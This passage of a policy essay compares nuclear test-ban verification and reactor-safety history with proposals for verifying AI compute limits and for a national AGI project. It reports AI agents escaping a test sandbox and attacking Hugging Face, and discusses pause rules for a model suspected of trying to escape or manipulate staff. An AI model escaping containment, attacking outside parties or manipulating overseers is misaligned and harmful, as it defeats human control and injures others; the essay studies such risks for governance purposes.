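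However, the worldwide network also recorded ordinary earthquakes, and its data helped establish the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. Seismology would probably not have been better off with funding of $0.7 million a year.

The worst distortions came from how governments used the results. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested the bombs, announced that instruments had detected the 1957 underground test no more than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to about 2,300 miles. *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how Soviet and American scientists at the test-ban talks disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data. Public data would have let outsiders check who was right, though it would not have ended these arguments.

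A later dispute shows how a technical choice can turn into an accusation. A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and monitors had to estimate an explosion's power, *Y*, from its seismic magnitude, *m*. Richards and Zavales give these formulas, which scientists published in 1981 and 1992:

*Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y*

*Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y*

The two differ because seismic waves lose less energy in the rock beneath the Soviet site. A Soviet test at exactly 150 kilotons would have had a magnitude of about 6.1. Anyone who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would have estimated about 470 kilotons and concluded that the Soviet Union was cheating. The Reagan administration did accuse it of probably breaking the limit. The two countries renegotiated the treaty's verification arrangements between 1982 and 1990, which changed American attitudes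 to Soviet compliance. But *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) concludes that the negotiations also showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends.

Better detection did not by itself produce agreement. In the three decades after 1963, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. They did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the United States has never ratified it. One reason is that many officials wanted to keep testing, regardless of how well tests could be detected. America's military chiefs supported the 1963 treaty only on condition that an extensive underground programme continued.

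Vela is therefore good evidence that a state can direct research into detection, though it only weakly supports the idea that such research leads to treaties. According to the Seismological Society of America, Vela and its successors at the Defense Department did provide the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations. The research was also useful without a treaty, because the United States wanted to know about foreign tests anyway. A government could likewise choose AI projects that would be useful without a treaty. Methods for locating chips, for example, would help it enforce its existing export controls even if no country signed an agreement on AI.

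### What an AI inspector would have to detect

Most proposed agreements on AI limit the computing power that goes into training a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four set a strict limit on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years.

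Until governments choose a limit, therefore, researchers can't know how small a site they must be able to find. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly enough for those 10,000 chips, mainly because of their cooling equipment, but they are much less reliable for smaller sites. Detection will get harder as AI progresses, because developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, so a limit would have to fall over time to cover the same dangers. Vela's researchers had an easier target, because a five-kiloton explosion was no harder to detect in 1970 than in 1960.

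An inspector would also need to know where the chips are. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Of 20.2 million chips already sold, researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner using public information. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced. Investigators who know a chip's owner may still not know which building it is in.

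If a rule requires safety tests, an inspector must also check that the model a company runs is the one the testers examined, but the company will want to keep its model and its customers' data secret. Scher and Thiergart say an ideal check would show that chips are not part of a large training run while revealing almost nothing else about what the chips are doing.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus more on declared data centres than on hidden ones, even though finding hidden sites is the task most likely to become impossible as limits fall. This looks like a gap that a government should fill. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that progress on it may also be harder, but a government with good satellites and spies is better placed to try than a university.

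### The technical routes and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, one records the data that passes between chips, and another measures physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Using several layers makes sense because a power meter still works if a chip's software is faulty, and an engineer can still report her employer if both fail.

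The power meter has had the most encouraging recent results. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200 chip. It used 930 five-second recordings, made while the chip trained or ran 17 language models or did 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. A program sorted the recordings into training, running a finished model, and other work, and was right 97% of the time, even with models it had not seen before. Training was especially easy to recognise because the chip's power use changes when it updates the model.

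This was one chip whose operator was not trying to hide anything. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an operator who is, and examines the amount of computation rather than the kind. It derives an upper limit on how much computation could be hidden given a particular power record. Such a limit may be more useful for a treaty than a program that sorts recordings, because it allows for the worst case. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers the related problem of checking a company's declaration against the current its chips draw.

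Inspectors could check the model in use by recording a data centre's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips as evidence of what they did. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from data, and it changes if the data change. Inspectors could later repeat a random sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. The sample can be fairly small, because if 1% of a company's declarations are false, repeating 300 jobs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

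Timing can help show where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

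Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives the ratings for the most relevant ones. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs more engineering but no fundamental scientific discovery.

| Mechanism | What it could show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | What equipment is present | Ready now |
| Power monitoring | That a site does a lot of computing | Ready now; near-term for recognising AI training |
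| Programs that recognise training | What kind of work chips are doing | Ready now if the operator cooperates; near-term if not |
| Register of chips | Who has which chips | Near-term |
| Timing signals | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Secure areas inside chips | Which program or model ran | Needs research |
| Proof of training | How a developer produced a model | Needs research |
| Counters built into chips | How much computing took place | Needs research |

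The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they began in January 2027, the counters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require the counters everywhere. Devices that inspectors can attach to existing data centres avoid much of this delay, so they are probably the better investment for a government that might want an agreement within five years.

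### What an inspector may conclude from an alarm

A detection rate by itself says little about whether an alarm is correct. Suppose 1,000 data centres have promised not to train new models, and ten of them break the promise. A sensor raises an alarm at 97% of the sites that are training and, by mistake, at 3% of the sites that are not. In general,

*chance that an alarm is correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

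where *p* is the share of sites breaking the rule, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Here the sensor raises 9.7 correct alarms on average (10 × 0.97) and 29.7 false ones (990 × 0.03). The chance that an alarm is correct is 9.7 / 39.4, or about 25%.

The sensor is good enough to decide which sites to inspect, but far too unreliable to justify sanctions. Three out of four alarms would be false. Inspectors would still find nearly all the offenders by visiting the sites with alarms, about 39 in total, and could leave the other 961 alone. Only about one in 3,200 sites without an alarm would be breaking the rule.

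A second sensor could help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, alarms from both sensors at one site would be correct 91% of the time. But if some permitted kind of work sets off both sensors, the second alarm may add almost no evidence.

Cutting the false alarm rate from 3% to 0.1% would raise the chance that an alarm is correct from about 25% to about 90%, while raising the detection rate from 97% to 100% would leave it at about 25%. A government should set a target for false alarms as well as for detection, and pay researchers to measure false alarms on many kinds of ordinary computing work. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published study of how often power-based methods mistake other computing for AI training.

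Gargiulo and Kulp have since provided some evidence, but only for single chips and five-second recordings. One chip produces 17,280 such recordings a day. If 3% of them gave false alarms, an inspector would get 518 a day from that chip alone, so researchers still need a reliable way to combine recordings into one judgement about a whole site. Romney's mistake in 1959 also concerned false alarms. Officials expected hundreds of suspicious earthquakes a year, which made a test ban look impossible to enforce, and it took years of public research to show they were wrong.

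### Who does the work and who might pay for it

The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on checking compliance with AI rules, and calls even that number optimistic. Small non-profit groups do much of the research, probably with money from philanthropists. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open questions, including how governments could monitor computing power they already know about. Barnett and Scher want the world to be able to halt frontier AI development and expect that it will need to. Governments that disagree may prefer to have their own experts. Yet none of the three areas in the first round of DARPA's AI Forge was about checking compliance.

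In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" AI systems that do AI research. The next month the Institute for Progress published a response, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). They do not recommend slowing down now, but they want the government to be able to agree on limits with other countries if it needs to. Without better verification, they argue, the government would have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut data centres down altogether.

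Under the proposal, CAISI (now CAISSI) and industry would jointly lead a consortium. The consortium would decide what inspectors need to be able to check and by when, give grants, and provide hardware on which researchers could build and try to break their devices. It would also build a data centre to show that the parts work together at a reasonable cost. Separately, DARPA would develop working prototypes, with Vela as the precedent, and the National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science, perhaps through its X-Labs. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres.

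The consortium would also offer prizes. An earlier series of cryptography prizes paid out over $4 million, and the winners made the calculations 2.3 to 11.3 times faster on average, depending on the category. In a more ambitious contest, teams would get small groups of chips and sign mock agreements with each other. They could win money by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. Such a contest would be much better than testing devices on volunteers, although the Institute for Progress admits that no contest can match a determined foreign intelligence service.

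The plan is ambitious for an agency that expected to receive about $10 million in 2026. A good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions, which is why the Institute for Progress wants companies to donate hardware and Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year. Donated hardware would make the centre dependent on companies, as UK AISI is for access to models. Companies that might later have to obey the rules would also help decide what inspectors can check. They have to be involved because the devices must work in their data centres, but the government should keep the final decision on what to measure, and it should publish the error rates.

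Finding people may be harder than finding money. An increase of about 25-fold, as in American seismology, would take the field from 50 people to 1,250. Most of them would have to come from fields such as chip security, cryptography and electrical engineering. Myers's study of medical researchers suggests that recruiting them is affordable only if the new problems are close to their current work, as problems involving power meters and secure chips probably are.

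Some rules are harder to check than a limit on computing power. The Institute for Progress gives the example of an agreement that lets companies use a certain kind of training only to improve alignment. It says this may be impossible to verify even in principle, because an inspector would have to judge the purpose of the training. Research into compliance verification is therefore better suited to state direction than alignment research is, but only when the rule concerns something inspectors can measure, such as the number, location or activity of chips.

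Other countries may also distrust a device that the American government helped to design. The Institute for Progress acknowledges this but thinks speed matters more than foreign support. That may be a mistake for any device meant for a treaty with China. In 1959, Soviet negotiators rejected American data partly because the Americans hadn't used the instruments both sides had agreed on, and the two countries lost months arguing about it. The Institute for Progress does recommend that American and Chinese officials discuss which technologies they would accept. The officials could go further and have engineers from both countries test the same power meters on the same chips before either government relies on the results.

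## A single national AI project with safety inside it

In most of the programmes described so far, companies train the models and a government pays other people to research their safety. A state could instead build the most advanced AI itself, in one central project, and have its safety researchers work inside that project.

Samuel Hammond's 2023 proposal also called for a central project, but one devoted to safety research. The projects people discuss now would aim first at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a project, modeled on the Manhattan Project.

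State ownership became a more common topic in 2026. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution produces calls for nationalisation. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want more state involvement but have not asked for nationalisation, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, suspects them of trying to pass their legal liabilities to the government.

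### The case for one project

The argument that one project would be safer than several companies has four premises:

1. Safety researchers would work with the strongest models, which companies now share only voluntarily.
2. A single government project would be harder to steal from.
3. Companies would no longer race each other and neglect safety.
4. Someone would have the authority to stop.

Access is probably the best of these reasons. Researchers inside the project could see how it trained its models, and could ask for a second version of a model, trained slightly differently, to find out what had caused a failure. But working for the organisation that trains a model does not guarantee this kind of access. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its existing computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. It disbanded the team less than a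 year later, and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. The managers of a national project would also have to choose between safety experiments and faster progress.

The security argument concerns a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect weights from determined states without government help. If each of *n* projects has an independent chance *p* of losing its weights, then

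*chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If three companies each have a 10% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 27%, while a single project with the same protection would have a 10% risk. However, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single project might provoke more serious attacks. If these raised its risk above 27%, merging the companies would make theft more likely. The government could instead help protect the companies separately. Cutting the risk for each to 3.5% would make the three together about as safe as the single project at 10%.

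A national project also has to contain its models. In July 2026, tens of thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a sandbox found a weakness, reached the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, uses this incident to show how poorly AI fits the comparison with nuclear weapons. Armies can guard a bomb, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their models widely. A national project would not need to sell anything, so it could more easily keep its models off the internet, but it would then have to give up every use that requires a connection.

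### Racing and the authority to stop

One project would end the race between American companies, though teams within it might still compete. Hastings-Woodhouse sees a particular advantage in having one set of rules about when to pause. Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, let the company weaken its safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it.

Forethought replies that regulation could also slow the race, and that competition sometimes helps safety. Rival companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. They would have no reason to do this if they all belonged to the same project.

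China's response could matter more. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead, and pooling every company's chips would gain it another six. The project could then spend up to 15 months on safety without falling behind. But if China responded by pooling its own chips and gained eight months, the American lead would shrink to seven months, less than the original nine. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Forethought considers the overall effect on the race with China unclear.

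Companies have financial reasons not to stop. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years and cannot cancel about 80% of it. On those figures, Anthropic would owe around $414 billion even if it paused. The article goes a little too far in claiming that no American authority can halt frontier AI, since the government used export controls in June to restrict two of Anthropic's models. But those controls applied only to models Anthropic had already built, while a national project could stop the training itself.

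Gibbons adds a democratic argument for public authority. An American president can launch nuclear weapons alone, but voters choose the president and Congress can impeach them. The head of an AI company makes decisions that could affect millions of people without such a mandate. Gibbons proposes overseeing and regulating every developer, which would not require the government to build AGI.

A government with the authority to stop may also be unwilling to use it. President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development in September 2026 and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A pause would be especially hard to explain if Congress had created the project to beat China. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had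 found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for this reason, but nearly everyone else carried on.

Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single Western project would do more harm than good. It worries mainly about power, because a small group that controlled the only advanced AI and worked closely with the president could be very difficult to remove. Forethought has seen no plan with strong enough checks, and asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it was powerful.

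### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a central AGI project less dangerous if the government starts one, and takes no position on whether it should. The recommendations draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on unexpected answers. Such interviews are a good way to collect ideas but give little evidence that the ideas would work, particularly as Hastings-Woodhouse does not report how many people took part or how far they agreed.

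| Safety feature | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical teams report regularly, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability |
| Pauses | Any member of the technical staff can halt training at once, but longer pauses need senior approval |
| Oversight board | Civilian technical experts have legal power to approve or refuse major steps |
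| Audit and risk monitoring | One team looks for faults in the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks other countries' progress and prepares for events such as the theft of a model |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with an AI agreement |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits how far AI systems may speed up or control the project's own research |

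The rules for pausing training are the most detailed. An engineer who suspected that a model was trying to escape would tell one designated colleague, who would halt the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the pause in writing within an hour, and only the board could extend it indefinitely. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.

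The board would also have to approve each new stage of a model's development. The technical teams would have to present a safety case before a training run, after the main part of it, before anyone in the project used the model, and before the model gained access to new systems. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board accepted the safety case.

These rules would give safety researchers real power, but Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed the rules would have to stop and wait for scientific breakthroughs. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this, but the politicians who had funded a race might not, and they could change the law that gave the board its power.

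### Looser control and an Apollo-style programme

Some analysts predict, rather than recommend, "soft nationalisation", in which the American government gradually gains control of AI companies without owning them. It could place permanent inspectors inside them, require approval for large training runs, or demand board seats. This would preserve competition and avoid the legal and financial difficulties of a takeover.

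The cost of a takeover supports their prediction. Anthropic hopes to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, and OpenAI wants one of $1.4 trillion. Buying both at those prices would cost about $3.4 trillion. The Apollo programme's share of the American economy would be roughly $100 billion a year today, so the purchase would equal about 34 years of spending at that rate. Smaller stakes are more realistic, and Trump told *TIME* that he might buy some. But a stake does not necessarily bring control. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and got no board seat.

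This kind of control could provide two of the main benefits of a central project, since inspectors would have access to the models and officials could refuse a training run. But companies would still compete, and the government would still need people who could recognise a dangerous run.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) call for a large national programme that is open and civilian, like Apollo. They argue that secret, military development would make the public suspicious and might start the arms race with China that it was meant to win. They also doubt that AGI would be a "wonder weapon", and expect the country that uses AI most widely to benefit most.

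Research on safety and security is one of the programme's seven aims, alongside others such as spreading AI through the economy and producing more electricity. The programme includes safety largely because serious accidents would reduce public trust in AI and slow its adoption. That is a reason to prevent accidents, but also to keep quiet about research that might alarm people. A programme with these aims would need someone outside it who could publish bad news.

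### The Genesis Mission

The US government already has a large national AI programme, though its goal is not to build AGI. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research using AI. According to Riddle's NPR report, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, it is a $5 billion initiative.

The Energy Department moved quickly, inviting proposals in March 2026 and announcing 278 awards on July 22. Universities received 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI* (2026). Wisconsin's awards are worth $500,000 to $750,000 each and last nine months. If the others are similar, the first round will cost about $140 million to $210 million. AI Forge has moved more slowly,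 and its budget is less than a hundredth as large.

Part of the explanation may be that many scientists could take part without changing their subject much. Riddle interviewed Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, who learned in January that the federal programme funding his work was ending. His laboratory was already developing AI to design genomes, so he wrote a proposal for Genesis and won an award. This fits Myers's finding that researchers mostly apply for money close to their existing work.

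Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, says the purpose is to accelerate science and improve American industry and quality of life. Patrick McCray, a historian of science, describes the aim as economic competitiveness. Wisconsin's five projects deal with physics, mineral extraction, nuclear fusion and supercomputers, and none is about making AI safe. One will build a team of AI agents that works like "an autonomous research group", so there will soon be more such agents, and researchers ought to study their reliability.

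Genesis is good evidence that a government can organise AI research quickly when the work serves aims it already has. It also suggests that safety will not become a major part of a national AI programme unless someone makes it an explicit goal.

### How the Atomic Energy Commission treated reactor safety

Chessen and Martell attribute the public's loss of trust in nuclear power to its association with weapons and to fear of radiation. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also deserves some of the blame. Congress created it in 1946 to run what was practically a government monopoly. In 1954 Congress opened the industry to private companies and gave the AEC two jobs that were hard to combine. It had to encourage the use of nuclear energy and also protect the public from it, according to an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

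These jobs soon came into conflict. In 1956 the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety warned that nobody knew enough to be sure that a new kind of reactor would be safe at a site near Detroit. The AEC approved its construction anyway and at first withheld the committee's letter. In response, Congress required the committee to publish its reports. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming anyone.

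In 1961 the AEC put its regulators under their own director, separate from the managers who developed reactors. But the development side kept the money for safety experiments. Milton Shaw, who had worked on the navy's reactors under Admiral Hyman Rickover, ran that side from 1964. He thought strict quality control would do more for safety than research on accidents, and his priority was the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses.

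Meanwhile, companies were ordering much larger reactors. If one of these lost its cooling water, the fuel could melt and break through the containment building, so safety depended on an emergency cooling system. The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho in the early 1960s to study such accidents, but the reactor did not run its first nuclear test until December 1978.

Researchers in Idaho had only a small model to test. In late 1970 and early 1971, they found that most of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model was very different from a real power station, so this did not prove that real systems would fail, but the AEC had no full-scale test to show that they would work. It issued interim rules in June 1971 and continued to license reactors.

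Public hearings on the rules began in January 1972. They took up 135 days over a year and a half, and the transcripts filled more than 22,000 pages. Daniel Ford, an economics graduate still in his twenties, was one of the AEC's most effective critics. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, an account from the time, describes him as a leader of the movement to make the country reconsider nuclear power. Under questioning, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories admitted doubts about the rules. The AEC had employed people who understood the problem, but their views became public only because outsiders pressed them.

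### Why Congress split the agency

In 1973 the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw, who then resigned. This came too late to save the agency. On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed a law splitting it, and its successors opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a new energy research agency took over development.

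Congress split up the AEC partly because it distrusted the agency. After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress also wanted to bring the government's scattered energy research together, and an agency that promoted every kind of energy could hardly regulate one of them. The law gave the NRC its own research office, so the regulators could finally pay for experiments.

When the Idaho test reactor began operating, emergency cooling worked better than the standard calculations had predicted. The AEC had probably been right that the systems would work, but it had neglected the research and so could not prove this when people asked. A national AI project that neglected safety research could likewise be unable to prove that a safe model was safe.

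Separation did not solve everything. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small leak. Both the AEC and the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks. A presidential commission found that the NRC had kept some of the AEC's promotional attitude.

Rickover's navy programme is the best evidence that promotion and safety can succeed in one organisation. It designed reactors, supervised their operation and enforced its own safety rules, and the navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident. But Rickover stayed in charge for over 30 years, kept to designs his engineers understood well, and built reactors for crews who lived beside them. An AGI project would build something its engineers did not fully understand, probably under a new president every four or eight years.

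### Access without building the technology

Supporters of a central project can reply that separation leaves safety researchers without access or influence. UK AISI can test only what companies choose to share, and it can't stop a release. People who meet a model's developers every day may notice problems that an outsider wouldn't know to ask about. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 report on chemical risks that warned against completely separating the people who assess risks from those who manage them, because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse still prefers a separate risk team, given the pressure to win a race, but suggests it meet the safety teams every week.

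This reply is strong against separate institutes that depend on goodwill but weaker against separate bodies with legal powers. The NRC does not build reactors, yet it can refuse a licence and has inspectors based permanently at nuclear power stations. Congress could similarly give an outside body its own researchers and computing power, the right to test a national project's models before each new stage, and the power to delay that stage. The same law could apply to private companies, so officials would have access and authority without having to take over the industry.

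Secrecy would make such a body harder to run. If the whole project were classified, most outside scientists could not examine its evidence, and nobody like Ford could question the researchers in public. Some safety work can avoid this problem. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends putting research on compliance verification outside the core project, at an Energy Department laboratory, because devices for checking a treaty are less sensitive than the models. The researchers would need less strict security clearances and could work with foreign colleagues, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988 when they jointly tested methods for measuring nuclear explosions.
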